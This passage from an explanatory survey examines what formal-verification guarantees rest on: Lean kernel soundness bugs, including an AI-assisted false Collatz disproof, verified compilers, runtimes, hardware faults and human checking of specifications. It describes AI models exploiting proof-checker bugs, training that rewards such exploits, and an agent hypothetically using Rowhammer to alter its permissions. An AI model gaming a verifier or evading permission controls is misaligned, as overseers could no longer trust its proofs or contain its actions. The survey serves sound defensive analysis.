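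Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, written with the help of AI. The conjecture says that if you take any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Mathematicians have tried to settle the conjecture for nearly a century. Lean's official kernel and a week-old copy of nanoda both accepted Kumar's disproof.

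The disproof was false. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan extracted a short proof of False from it and reported the bug. The Lean team had a fix an hour later and released it the same day. This time comparator gave no protection, as the Lean team acknowledged in its notes on version 4.32.2.

Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), explained in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that two unrelated bugs were involved. The official kernel left part of a nested inductive type unchecked. Nanoda checked that part but failed to verify a type name in projections. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug independently, and the fix had come out a week before Gopinathan's report, so an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the disproof. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the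 fix, suggested that models had become strong enough to find such bugs.

Readers of the Collatz disproof could tell it was cheating. According to a comment in *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, Kumar published it partly to promote a company that uses Candle, a verified proof checker he had helped write. A less friendly author would have hidden the trick more carefully, and perhaps chosen a less famous conjecture.

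### The August bugs

The release notes for Lean 4.33.0, from 10 August, list 12 changes to improve the kernel's soundness or robustness. Four fix definite soundness bugs in the kernel, including the two from July. Two of these four bugs could also have fooled someone who used comparator without an external checker.

On 21 August, the team released fixes for three more ways to prove False. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found all three with the company's internal models and reported them.

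The recursor bug came from a shortcut in how the kernel tests whether two expressions are equal. The test is sound, meaning that it never accepts unequal expressions, but incomplete, since it rejects some equal ones. It can therefore confirm that *A* = *B* and *B* = *C* but fail to confirm that *A* = *C*. To avoid repeating work, the kernel grouped together expressions that it had found equal, so after confirming *A* = *B* and *B* = *C*, it would also accept *A* = *C*. The result of a test thus depended on which tests had run before it. With a carefully designed inductive type, the kernel got different results at two stages of building the recursor. The recursor's stated type then disagreed with the rule for calculating with it, which led to a proof of False.

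The second bug was in the test for whether an expression is a proposition, which the kernel uses when it checks projections. The third was in the runtime, the software that supports the kernel, which could corrupt its own memory when a counter overflowed. Lean's notes on version 4.33.1 record how other checkers fared. The table also includes the Collatz bug for comparison.

| Bug in Lean's official checker | nanoda | lean4lean |
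|---|---|---|
| Unchecked part of a nested inductive type (July) | Free of this bug, but a week-old copy had another that let the disproof through | Had the same bug |
| Equality answers that depended on earlier questions (August) | Rejected both known exploits | Rejects the public test |
| Faulty test for propositions (August) | Also accepted the false proof | Probably free of the bug |
| Counter overflow in the runtime (August) | Unaffected | Relies on the same runtime |

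The recursor bug is now part of a public collection of tests for Lean checkers. Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* shows results for 18 programs: 12 reject the false proof, four accept it, and two give no verdict. The four that accept it include an old version of the official kernel and a program that, judging by its name, only parses the input. Some of the 12 that reject it may share code or ideas with nanoda, since two are named still-nanoda and sokonanoda. The official kernel already had the bug in version 4.28.0, several releases before the fix, so the March search may have missed it.

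The Lean team responded by fixing the bugs and adding safeguards. According to Lean's notes on version 4.34.0, the kernel now checks the recursors it generates. It also rejects some odd definitions that only the software running before it used to catch, and limits the size of the numbers it calculates with. Most of these safeguards make the kernel longer, so a ranking by size would score it lower for having them.

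### Are several kernels better than one?

In March, de Moura argued that Lean's best protection was having many independent kernels. People write them in different languages, so a mistake in one is unlikely to appear in the others, and a false proof would have to get past all of them. According to Lean's slides from June 2026, disagreements between two kernels also reveal bugs that neither would catch alone.

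The Collatz case looks like a clear counterexample, and Paulson treated it as one within two days of the bug report. In *Why is it all in the kernel* (2026), he argues that saving proofs for other programs to check wastes memory. He compares it to towing a spare car in case of a breakdown, then finding that the spare doesn't start either. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

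Paulson also blames the design of Lean and Rocq. For most of the twentieth century, logicians assumed as few axioms as they could and derived the rest of mathematics from them. Paulson thinks proof assistants that store proofs have tended to put everything into the kernel, while LCF showed long ago that a system can be secure without storing proofs. He acknowledges that someone may find a monstrous bug in Isabelle tomorrow.

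De Moura drew the opposite lesson from the same event. The attack needed a different bug in each of two programs, and one had already been fixed, so a second kernel helps as long as users keep it up to date. The August results partly support de Moura. Nanoda rejected both exploits of the recursor bug, so anyone running it alongside the official kernel would have been safe from them. This weakens Paulson's argument, but it isn't quite the example he asked for, because the people who found the bug already knew that the proofs were false. The faulty test for propositions supports Paulson, since nanoda also accepted the false proof that exploited it.

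How much a second kernel helps depends on where the proofs come from. Suppose that each of two kernels wrongly accepts one honest but mistaken proof in a million, and that their errors are independent. Both then accept the same mistaken proof only once in a million million. An attacker, however, chooses the proof. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a kernel has a bug the attacker can find, again independently for each, and that one proof can exploit both bugs. Then the attacker can fool both kernels with a probability of 1%. The second kernel has reduced the risk by a factor of ten instead of a million. (A later section looks at experiments on whether independently written programs really do fail independently.)

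Most users still worry mainly about honest mistakes, and checking proofs with several kernels seems to work well against these. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof has hundreds of thousands of lines of Lean. De Moura said in an October interview with Superinteressante (*Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*) that community members had checked it with programs they had built themselves. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, in about 17 million lines of Lean. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the non-profit that develops Lean ran its checker on the proof and declared "full confidence" in it.

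Nobody can read a proof of that length, which removes the protection that worked for the Collatz disproof. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, two specialists in formal methods, Max and Thomas, bet $256 on whether, within a year, an AI-generated proof of an important result will pass comparator and take experienced Lean users at least 48 hours to expose as flawed. Max expects this to happen, partly because AI companies train models by rewarding them for proofs that Lean accepts. If a kernel has a bug, this training also rewards models for exploiting it.

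Thomas expects more soundness bugs but thinks people will notice the cheating. Most exploits need unusual commands or strangely formed definitions, which are easy to search for even in a huge file. For example, if one prints the malformed definition from the Collatz disproof as ordinary Lean code and reads it back in, Lean reports an error. Thomas is relying on tools that inspect a proof in several ways and on the people who use them. Neither is part of the kernel, so counting the kernel's lines would not measure this protection.

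### Checkers with proofs of their own

Another approach is to prove that the checker works. Carneiro wrote lean4lean in Lean so that proofs about it could also be written in Lean. It can check all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and takes 20% to 50% longer than the official kernel. The larger part of the project is to write down Lean's logic precisely and prove that the program follows it. As of the latest version of the paper, this work had uncovered one soundness bug in the kernel.

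The proof is far from complete. It covers parts of the checker but not inductive types, and the formal account of the logic still lacks the exact conditions that an inductive definition must meet. Carneiro adapted lean4lean's treatment of inductive types from the official kernel, so lean4lean is only partly independent of that kernel and inherited the Collatz bug. De Moura thinks that finishing the proof for inductive types would have exposed the error.

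The work also uncovered an error in a human proof that had seemed to support Lean's kernel for about five years. In 2019, Carneiro published a proof of unique typing, the claim that any two types of a Lean expression are equal. The proof assigned each typing fact to a level and assumed that combining facts from levels *i* and *j* by substitution would give a fact no higher than the larger of *i* and *j*. The result can actually be as high as *i* + *j*, so the 2024 paper lists unique typing as a conjecture. Carneiro still believes it, and Lean's consistency can be proved without it, but the proof that the checker is correct needs some version of it.

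Even a finished proof would leave something to trust. Consider two statements:

- *S*: everything that the checker accepts follows from Lean's rules.
- *C*: no proof of False follows from Lean's rules.

Together, *S* and *C* imply that the checker never accepts a proof of False. *S* is about whether a program follows its rules, and nothing in principle prevents Lean from proving it. *C* says that the rules themselves are consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system capable of ordinary arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so Lean can prove *C* only if *C* is false. In that case Lean could prove anything, including *C*, because an inconsistent system can prove every statement.

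Mathematicians can prove *C* in a stronger system, but they have to trust that system. For example, Carneiro showed in 2019 that Lean is consistent if standard set theory remains consistent after adding any finite number of inaccessible cardinals, which are extremely large infinite sets. That result doesn't apply directly to Lean 4 because of features added since then.

John Harrison, who wrote HOL Light, met the same limit in 2006. He used HOL Light to prove that its logic is consistent when the axiom that an infinite set exists is left out. To prove the full logic consistent, he had to add a stronger axiom. His model of the kernel also left out definitions, the part where Kunčar and Popescu later found Isabelle's contradiction. Kumar and others have since covered definitions, and Candle, the checker Kumar's company uses, is a verified implementation of HOL Light's logic.

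The proof of *S* needs a checker too. If Lean checks a proof about lean4lean, a bug in Lean's kernel could make that proof worthless. An honest author's proof is unlikely to hit such a bug by accident, and other kernels can check the same proof, so this circularity is less serious than it looks. It is a more serious problem if an untrusted AI wrote the proof.

Smaller checkers do seem easier to verify. A verified version of HOL Light's logic exists, while the much larger job of verifying Lean is unfinished. The difference also reflects years of work and the choice of logic, but it fits Anderson's original argument that security mechanisms should be small so that people can analyse them completely.

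Breitner's lean-inductive-models may bring some of this advantage to Lean. It translates inductive types into simpler ones and checks those, so the result depends less on the kernel's complicated built-in rules. It rejected both exploits of the recursor bug. This is close to the honest toil that Paulson recommends, though other kernels could still check the finished proof, as de Moura wants.

### What explains the failures?

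Besides size, these kernels differ in age, use, exposure to attack and the complexity of their logic, and the cases above give some evidence about each.

Heavy use is weak evidence that a proof checker is sound against an attacker. Lean has more than 250,000 installations, and its users have formalised over 270,000 theorems in its mathematical library, yet the bugs behind the three August fixes had remained undiscovered. All three required deliberately constructed inputs, so ordinary proofs would hardly ever have revealed them. Age is weak evidence for the same reason. Lean 3's clean record is impressive, but it dates from before AI models could search for soundness bugs.

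Exposure to attack probably explains the largest change in the figures. In March, the search had found no proof of False in Lean's official kernel. By the end of August, the release notes listed at least six soundness bugs in the kernel itself, as well as the one in the runtime. Stronger models were probably searching harder, since the kernel had surely not become that much worse in five months. The number of known bugs therefore depends on both how many bugs there are and how much effort has gone into finding them. HOL Light may have few known bugs partly because fewer people have a reason to attack it.

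The complexity of the logic seems a better explanation than size for where the bugs were. Two years before the Collatz disproof, Carneiro had named large-number arithmetic, nested inductive types and primitive projections as the additions that had complicated Lean's kernel. The bug behind the disproof was in nested inductive types. Nanoda's bug was in projections, and so was the check that the faulty test for propositions should have triggered. In August, the Lean team also stopped supporting old versions of the library that the kernel uses for large numbers, because they contain errors that could lead to false theorems. Nanoda is much shorter than the official kernel but has to support the same complicated features, which may be why its small size gave it so little protection.

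HOL Light is both shorter and simpler, so we can't tell from its record whether length or simplicity makes the difference. Several of the small programs that check solver certificates have had soundness bugs, even though they use a simple logic and very little code. These cases don't establish how often such checkers fail.

Only four checkers had counts from the March search, which is also too few for statistics. Their bug counts didn't rise steadily with size, since nanoda had more known bugs than the larger official kernel. Even if they had, that order would occur by chance once in 24 times if size had nothing to do with bugs. The cases aren't independent either, because lean4lean copied part of the official kernel and nanoda implements the same logic.

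A fairer test would give the same AI model the same time and hints for each kernel, and measure how long it took to find a first proof of False. The time to the first proof matters more than the total number found, since an attacker needs only one. It would also help to compare kernels for the same logic that differ mainly in length, or to remove one feature at a time from a single kernel. A short checker is easier to read and verify, but until someone runs such a test, its length alone is weak evidence that it will withstand a capable attacker.

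## What do compilers, runtimes and hardware add to the trusted base?

Even a bug-free proof checker only verifies statements about a mathematical description of a program. An error in the compiler, runtime, operating system or processor can still make the running program violate a proven property.

One hypothetical failure in the payment example was a compiler that removes the test. Something similar happened to Native Client, Google's sandbox for running untrusted code in a web browser. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes how a routine change to the source code introduced the expression 1<<32, which shifts a 32-bit number by 32 places. C doesn't define the result of such a shift, so a compiler may do anything with it. The error was therefore in the source code, and the compiler was following the rules of C when it turned a safety check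 into an instruction that did nothing.

### Bugs around a verified compiler

CompCert is a C compiler with a correctness proof in Rocq. If compilation succeeds, and the source program never does anything that C leaves undefined, the resulting assembly code (a readable form of machine code) behaves as the source program should.

Yang and colleagues tested CompCert and ten other compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. The programs must avoid 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, because compilers may legitimately handle those differently. Each program ends by printing a number calculated from its variables. The team compiled each program with several compilers and compared the numbers. If one compiler's number differed from the majority's, that compiler was presumably wrong. They reported more than 325 bugs over three years. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid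 programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

In CompCert, six of the silent errors were in the front end, which prepares ordinary C for the verified stages and had no proof. For example, one version evaluated −1 ≤ 1 as false. Two more bugs arose because the proof relied on a description of the PowerPC processor that omitted a size limit. CompCert could therefore produce an instruction containing the number −44,432, although the instruction's 16-bit field can't hold a number below −32,768. The assembler, a separate program that turns assembly into machine code, rejected the instruction.

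The team found no bugs in CompCert's optimising stages, where it had found most of GCC's. CompCert's main developer extended the proof to some of the front end, partly in response to the team's bug reports. By early 2011, about six CPU-years of testing with Csmith had found no wrong-code errors in the development version. This is strong evidence that the proved stages are correct, though Csmith's programs contained no floating-point numbers, strings or recursion.

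Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, examined everything the proof leaves out. They too knew of no bug in the proved parts. Two of the known bugs were in the front end and a few in the descriptions of processors, but most were in the last stage, where unproved code expands some instructions and prints the result as text. In a variant of CompCert for a specialised processor, the instruction "nand" came out as "and", its opposite. On four types of processor, an error in the code for copying blocks of memory produced wrong programs without warning.

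Some of the errors were dormant. The proofs rely on lists of the registers (a processor's small internal stores) that each compound instruction may overwrite, and several lists were incomplete. This did no harm because CompCert kept nothing important in the unlisted registers. But a developer could have added an optimisation that stored important values there and proved it correct, and the compiler would then have produced wrong code.

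Monniaux and Boulmé remark that academics have paid less attention to the dull printing code than to other trusted parts, such as the tool that turns Rocq definitions into a runnable program. They know of no wrong code that came from that tool. Systematic tests of the printing code would probably have prevented more bugs.

Users can also rely on less unproven code without changing the compiler. CompCert has optional extensions that its proof doesn't cover, and *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes a control system for nuclear plants whose developers use CompCert but strictly avoid those extensions.

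### Bugs where proved code meets the rest

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that keep copies of data consistent across several servers. IronFleet was verified in Dafny, and the other two in Rocq. The team found 16 bugs through code review and testing.

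| Part of the system | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unproved code that connects the program to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi expected each request to arrive in one piece, and a partial one crashed the server |
| Verification tools | 3 | If a signal interrupted IronFleet's verification tool, it could approve an incorrect program |
| Specifications and their tests | 2 | IronFleet's specification didn't rule out carrying out a duplicated request twice |
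| Proved protocols | 0 | |

In another of the Verdi bugs, a client could hide a second command inside the name of a record. The server then carried out both commands and gave wrong answers to later requests. The proof did not rule this out, because it covered only what happened after the unproved code had split the incoming text into commands.

The team searched for more than eight months and looked specifically for errors in the protocols, which are known to be hard to get right, so finding none is impressive. The faulty connecting code was typically a few hundred lines long, a tiny fraction of the trusted base. But the study excluded bugs in the operating system, the core of the verifier and the hardware, so it can't show that those much larger components were more reliable.

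The cryptographic library HACL*, which supplies code to Firefox and Linux, has a longer record. According to *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026), it has 245,000 lines of proved source code and 1,800 lines of unproved C, less than 1% as much. Over nine years, its developers twice found errors in the specifications, but more often users found bugs in the unproved C, for instance on processors that the developers hadn't tested.

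These cases are good evidence that proof prevents bugs, and that what remains outside a proof deserves attention. They don't support using the number of lines in the trusted base as a measure of risk. A few hundred lines of new code that connect a proof to a network may well be riskier than an operating system with millions of lines, because far fewer people have used and tested the new code.

### A compression program written by AI

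kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an April 2026 attempt to break lean-zip, a compression program that ten AI agents wrote and verified in Lean. One of lean-zip's main theorems states that compressing any file smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation, so that Claude wouldn't know the code was verified and give up early, and told Claude to look for flaws. Claude ran 16 automated testing programs for about 19 hours, feeding lean-zip unusual or damaged files 105,823,818 times.

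The tests found no memory errors, a common type of flaw in older compression software, in lean-zip's own code. They found two bugs outside the proofs. The first was in the ZIP archive reader, which had no theorems. The reader did not check the size an archive listed for its contents, so a 156-byte file could make it request exabytes of memory and crash.

The second bug was in Lean's runtime. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + *n*, but the sum wrapped around if it reached 2⁶⁴. For *n* = 2⁶⁴ − 1, the runtime reserved only 23 bytes, then allowed the program to read a much longer file into them, overwriting whatever came next in memory. The overflow in the payment program was the same kind of mistake, but this one was in a layer that every Lean program shares, including Lean's proof checker. Lean (2026) released a fix in version 4.29.1 on 14 April.

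A 156-byte archive could trigger the second bug, in the runtime, only because the archive reader passed on the claimed size without checking it. A proof about the reader would have prevented this, but other programs could still have triggered the runtime bug.

### Cryptographic proofs that nobody ran

On 5 February 2026, the security firm Symbolic Software published several vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from Cryspen, a company that specialises in verified code. One of the flaws had caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. A week later, Cryspen co-founder Bhargavan replied that the guarantees covered only the verified modules, that users also had to trust the compiler and the verification tools, and that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code.

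Symbolic Software took this as an invitation, and Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* reports three errors inside the supposedly verified part ("CE Labs" is its name for Cryspen). One concerns ML-KEM, an encryption standard that stores some numbers in compressed form. To expand a number *x* from *d* bits, the standard calculates

(3329*x* + 2^(*d*−1)) / 2^*d*

and rounds down. The formal specification had the constant 1664 in place of 2^(*d*−1). With *d* = 1 and *x* = 0, the standard gives 0 and the specification gives 832.

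The program used the right formula, so a proof that it matched the specification should have failed, but the build settings made the prover accept that module without checking it. Another error was a lemma that numbers of up to 12 bits, such as 4,095, fit into one bit. The default settings skipped slow proofs, including the proof of this lemma, while the project's documentation described the module as fully verified.

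The final version of *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), Symbolic Software's study, counts 13 vulnerabilities, nine in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs. Both firms have a commercial interest in the argument, but anyone can redo the arithmetic above. It shows that a trusted base can include the build settings and whoever writes the documentation, but not that a completed proof failed. A tool that searches for commands that skip proofs, like the one in Philipp's verification farm, would have exposed the gap if it had covered the build settings.

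Symbolic Software also criticised hax, the tool that translates Cryspen's Rust code into F*, the language of the proofs. The firm's *The Verification Facade* (2026) reports that the translation has 35 stages without correctness proofs, and that the accompanying library assumes 113 operations instead of defining them. One of these rotates the bits of a number, which many ciphers do repeatedly. The library specifies only that the result is a number, so F* would accept a cipher that rotates by 15 places where the standard requires 16. Symbolic Software wrote its examples to demonstrate such gaps, and it accepts that hax gives real assurance for simple loops with precise specifications.

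### Two answers to one calculation

A Lean bug from September 2026 shows how a single command can enlarge the trusted base. Lean's kernel can evaluate an expression step by step from the logical definitions, or a command called native_decide can compile the expression, run it and accept the answer. Compiling is faster, but it is sound only if the compiled code always agrees with the definitions.

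While using GPT-5.6 to review code, the security firm Trail of Bits found a Lean function whose compiled code didn't match its logical definition. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes the function, which extracts part of a text. If someone asks for one byte at an extremely distant position, the logical definition gives an empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole original. Lean could therefore prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and from this contradiction the firm derived Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines.

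The bug was outside the kernel, and Lean's command for listing a theorem's axioms showed that the proof relied on the compiler, so readers who reject such proofs were safe from false theorems. But the disagreement also affected people who never used native_decide, if they proved something about a program that called this function and then ran the compiled version. Lean's developers fixed the associated memory problem within about three hours and the disagreement itself within five days.

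### How far can these layers be moved out?

A compiler can be compromised even when its source code is clean, so reading the source is not enough to establish that the compiler is trustworthy. Ken Thompson described such an attack in his 1984 Turing Award lecture. The attacker changes a compiler so that it adds a secret password whenever it compiles the program that handles logins. A second change makes it insert both changes whenever it compiles a compiler. The attacker compiles this version once and then restores the original source code. Anyone who then uses the infected compiler to build a new one from the clean source gets another infected compiler.

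David A. Wheeler's defence, published in 2005 and later tested on GCC, is to compile the compiler twice. Let *s* be the compiler's source code and *A* the suspect machine code. *A* should reproduce itself when it compiles *s*. An unrelated compiler *T* first compiles *s* to give *B*. *A* and *B* consist of different instructions because different compilers made them, but both should behave as *s* prescribes. *B* then compiles *s*, and the result should match *A* bit for bit. If it does, *A* contains no hidden addition, unless *T* contains one that would produce the same result.

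The method needs compilers that always give the same output for the same input, and it doesn't address ordinary bugs in *s*. It replaces trust in one compiler with the weaker assumption that an attacker hasn't corrupted both compilers in the same way. The Csmith tests are encouraging about accidental errors, since no two unrelated compilers gave the same wrong output for a test program.

CakeML, a dialect of ML with a verified compiler, goes further. *Verified CakeML Compiler Backend* describes how CakeML's developers ran the compiler on its own source code inside the logic of the proof assistant HOL4. Each translation step was a logical inference, so this produced machine code and a theorem that the code correctly implements the compiler. The proof also covers the runtime, including the part that frees unused memory and the large-number library. (Lean had trouble with both its runtime and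 its large-number library in August.) HOL4 itself still had to be built with ordinary tools, so a Thompson-style attack is conceivable, but it would have to make HOL4 accept a false theorem.

The proof assistant HOL Light was written in OCaml, which for years allowed programs to alter a string after creating it. According to *Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014), a program could therefore edit a theorem to state something other than what had been proved, even if the 400-line kernel was sound. In *Candle*, Abrahamsson, Myreen and Kumar closed such gaps with a version of HOL Light that runs on CakeML. They proved that every theorem its machine code exports is valid in higher-order logic.

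The proof about Candle still assumes that the processor follows its published description. Lööw, Kumar and colleagues (2019) removed part of that assumption in *Verified Compilation on a Verified Processor*. They designed a simple processor called Silver, proved that its circuit carries out its instructions correctly, and combined this with the proof about CakeML in a single theorem. They also ran the verified software on a reprogrammable chip. The theorem ends at the description of the circuit, so users still have to trust the chip and the tools that configured it. Silver was only a proof of concept, far simpler than the processors that run large AI models.

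The operating-system kernel seL4 is closer to everyday use. Its developers proved in Isabelle that its C code meets its specification, and they publish a list of what the proof assumes. The details vary between versions and processors, but the main assumptions have been these:

- The small amount of hand-written assembly code is correct.
- The start-up code leaves the kernel in the right initial state.
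- The kernel manages the processor's caches correctly.
- Devices that can write directly to memory are trustworthy, or special hardware restricts them.
- The hardware works as described.

For some processors, the compiler is not on the list of assumptions, because a separate tool proves that the machine code matches the C code. The developers also state that the proofs don't rule out timing leaks. Such a list is a good model for AI safety agendas, since a user can ask whether each assumption holds for a particular machine.

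### What remains in the hardware

A chip can malfunction even if its design is correct. In 2021, engineers at Meta described a processor core that calculated 1.1⁵³, rounded down, as 0 instead of 156, although it got 1.1⁵² right. The core gave no error message, and files disappeared from a database as a result of the mistake. Tests on hundreds of thousands of machines found hundreds of processors with such defects. No proof about a design can rule them out, because the defects are in individual chips.

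Repeating a calculation on different machines catches most faults of this kind. This is easy for a finished proof, which people can check as often as they like, but harder for a controller that has a fraction of a second to decide whether to shut a valve, unless its designers included several processors.

Attackers can exploit other faults. In some memory chips, rapidly reading one row many times can change bits in neighbouring rows, an effect known as Rowhammer. In 2015, researchers at Google used it to let an ordinary program take control of an operating system. An AI agent that can run its own programs might try to change the memory that holds its permissions in the same way. If it succeeded, the proof that the software never grants a forbidden permission would still be correct, but its assumption that memory changes only when a program writes to it would be false.

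Side channels are leaks through something other than a program's output, such as its running time. Suppose a program compares a guess with a password letter by letter and stops at the first difference. A guess with more correct letters at the start takes longer, so an attacker can find the password one letter at a time. Cryptographers avoid this by writing code whose running time doesn't depend on secrets, but a compiler may rewrite the code so that it does. Bhargavan acknowledges that Cryspen proves nothing about such leaks in its compiled programs. Processors have leaks of their own, as the Spectre attacks showed in 2018. An ordinary proof of correctness can't detect these leaks, because the program's output is still correct.

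*Granite* (2026) shows that proof can reduce this risk as well. It proves that a processor design leaks no more than a written contract allows. The design itself is outside the trusted base, which consists of about 700 lines of contract, descriptions of the memory and the outside world, Rocq's kernel, and the program that writes out the circuit for manufacture. The factory could still produce a chip that differs from that circuit.

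### What shared layers mean for the comparison

Nearly all the agendas in this comparison run their checkers and controllers on ordinary compilers, operating systems and chips. Suppose these shared layers total 10 million lines, and two agendas add 3,000 and 15,000 lines of their own. The second agenda's trusted base is then about 0.1% larger than the first's if the shared layers are counted, and five times as large if they are not. Only the count without shared layers is useful for comparing the agendas, though it leaves out most of what could fail.

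The shared layers also expose some agendas more than others. For instance, a robustness proof in exact arithmetic depends on how a processor rounds, while a proof about whole numbers doesn't. Exposure also depends on how people use a tool. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) presents a tool that verifies monitoring programs but still relies on Clang, an ordinary C compiler, to compile them correctly. Its developers consider the risk small because their programs use only a simple part of C. That is reasonable for code written in good faith, but agendas that let an untrusted AI write the software are more exposed to compiler bugs, because the AI could trigger them on purpose.

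In principle, any of the agendas could adopt CakeML, seL4 or a verified processor and shrink its trusted base by the same amount. An agenda that has already done so is safer today, but this reflects its engineering budget more than the merits of its approach.

Only some agendas need special secure hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro's provable contracts depend on chips that resist tampering and can authenticate themselves to other machines. Existing chips of this type have had bugs. To test an AI system that searches for vulnerabilities, *Mjolnir* (2026) collected 34 known security-relevant bugs in the core firmware of Caliptra, a root of trust. The security of the rest of a machine depends on such a component. Five of the bugs had entries in the public register of vulnerabilities, maintainers had fixed 22 without an entry, and seven concerned extra hardening. With Gemini 4 Argon, the system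 found 17 of the 34. Tegmark and Omohundro want proofs for such components, which should prevent many bugs of this kind, so these bugs are better evidence about current hardware than about their design.

Software also has to interpret a secure chip's evidence that it is genuine. *TrustMee* (2026) proposes a system in which each type of hardware comes with its own program for this. The system can confine such a program to protect the computer it runs on, but it can't detect when an authorised program gives the wrong result. Each additional type of hardware therefore adds another program that its users must trust.

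Proofs about secure hardware also have gaps. According to *Cerisier* (2026), earlier work verified models of secure hardware, or the hardware and firmware, but couldn't be used to prove that a protected program and the software relying on it stay secure together when arbitrary hostile code runs beside them. *Cerisier* offers a method for proving this on one experimental type of processor. An agenda that relies on secure hardware should therefore list the firmware, the keys and the programs that interpret the hardware's evidence as separate items, because a single entry for "computers" would hide the main difference between its trusted base and those of other agendas.

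## How well can people check specifications, world models and reported results?

Firmware and compilers are code, so people can count their lines, test them and sometimes prove them correct. People have to check a specification against an intention, a world model against part of the world, and a reported result against what a reader takes it to mean. Length is a poor guide to how hard these checks are. How often people get them right is a more direct measure, and researchers who measured this for short specifications found low accuracy.

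### Misreadings of temporal logic

Engineers often write rules for robots and controllers in linear temporal logic, which adds a few expressions about time to ordinary logic:

- *always x*: *x* is true now and at every later step
- *eventually x*: *x* is true now or at some later step
- *next x*: *x* is true at the next step
- *x until y*: *y* becomes true at some point, and *x* is true at every step before that

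Suppose the payment firm wants no money to leave before a manager approves, and writes "no payment until approval". If the manager approves nothing and the program pays nothing, the formula is false, because it requires approval to come at some point. It also doesn't restrict payments after the first approval, so a single approval permits any number of them.

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues began to study such errors after a roboticist explained the logic wrongly in a research talk and the audience didn't notice (*Little Tricky Logic*, 2022). They first had 90 students write questions for one another, then put the most revealing ones to 57 other students, 29 researchers who had used the logic before, and 11 students who thought aloud as they answered. A follow-up study by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues (*Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, 2024) added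 a version of the logic for processes that end. The table gives the share of wrong answers.

| Study | Participants | Formula into English | English into formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenman and colleagues, 2022 | 57 students on a logic course | 23% | 47% |
| | 11 students thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |
| | 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| Greenman and colleagues, 2024 | 40 students on a specialised course | 16% | 21–25% |
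| | 24 respondents from a symposium on temporal logic and their colleagues | 20% | 34% |
| | Students new to the logic | 39–48% | 63–66% |

The groups answered different sets of questions, so small differences between rows mean little. But every group did worse at writing formulas than at reading them, and even the symposium group got a third of its formulas wrong.

In the 2022 study, the most common writing error was leaving out an "always". For example, the rule that the acid tank's valve must stay shut once an alarm sounds is correctly written as "always (alarm implies always shut)". Without the second "always", the valve may open again as soon as the alarm stops. A valid proof that the controller satisfies this weaker formula would not show that it follows the rule.

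Participants had no tool to test what their formulas meant, but people writing real specifications might. Training may also help. In *Eventually, Understanding*, Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026) have turned the catalogue of misconceptions into teaching material.

### Does the specification guarantee what people want?

An auditor must decide whether every behaviour that the specification allows is acceptable, which is harder than translating a formula. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, tested 62 people on this. Each participant judged 30 cases, which showed a robot on a grid in a game of capture the flag, with rules for its movements in signal temporal logic, a relative of linear temporal logic that handles numbers and time limits. For each case, the participant had to say whether every route that obeyed the rules would win, at least one would lose, or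 no route could obey the rules.

On average, participants got 45% right. Half of the specifications in the experiment were valid, so always answering "yes" would have scored about 50%. People usually recognised valid specifications, but when the rules allowed the robot to lose, they were wrong more often than right, which is the more dangerous mistake. Siu and colleagues suspect that many participants looked for one winning route and stopped when they found it.

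Translating the formulas into English or drawing them as decision trees made no significant difference, although participants preferred the English. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but they were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The specifications had only 17 to 49 symbols, and Siu told MIT News they were "much shorter than anything you'd encounter in any real system". In Philipp's verification farm, people reviewed about 5,000 lines of specifications and copies.

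A follow-up study, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), tried to make people think harder. Each of the 55 participants judged ten specifications as either valid or invalid. Two of the three groups had to draw three winning routes before answering "valid", or one losing route before answering "invalid". These groups took about twice as long as the control group and scored 66% and 67%, not significantly better than the control group's 62%.

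The average scores in the two experiments, 45% and 65%, are closer than they look, because guessing gives 33% with three possible answers and 50% with two. If people either knew the answer or guessed at random, they knew it in about 18% of cases in the first experiment and 30% in the second.

These error rates don't describe professional audits, because most participants came from the general public, learned the notation that day and worked without software. Siu and colleagues review earlier research on a different specification language, which found that years of experience were the best predictor of accuracy. Still, the results mean that anyone who claims people can check a specification should provide evidence. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers that described temporal-logic specifications as interpretable or transparent, and none had tested this on people. Much less is known about how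 well people can check specifications in Lean and Dafny, the languages that several of the AI agendas use. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) describes a planned experiment in which engineers and AI models would read five specifications in Lean and in another notation, but it has no results yet.

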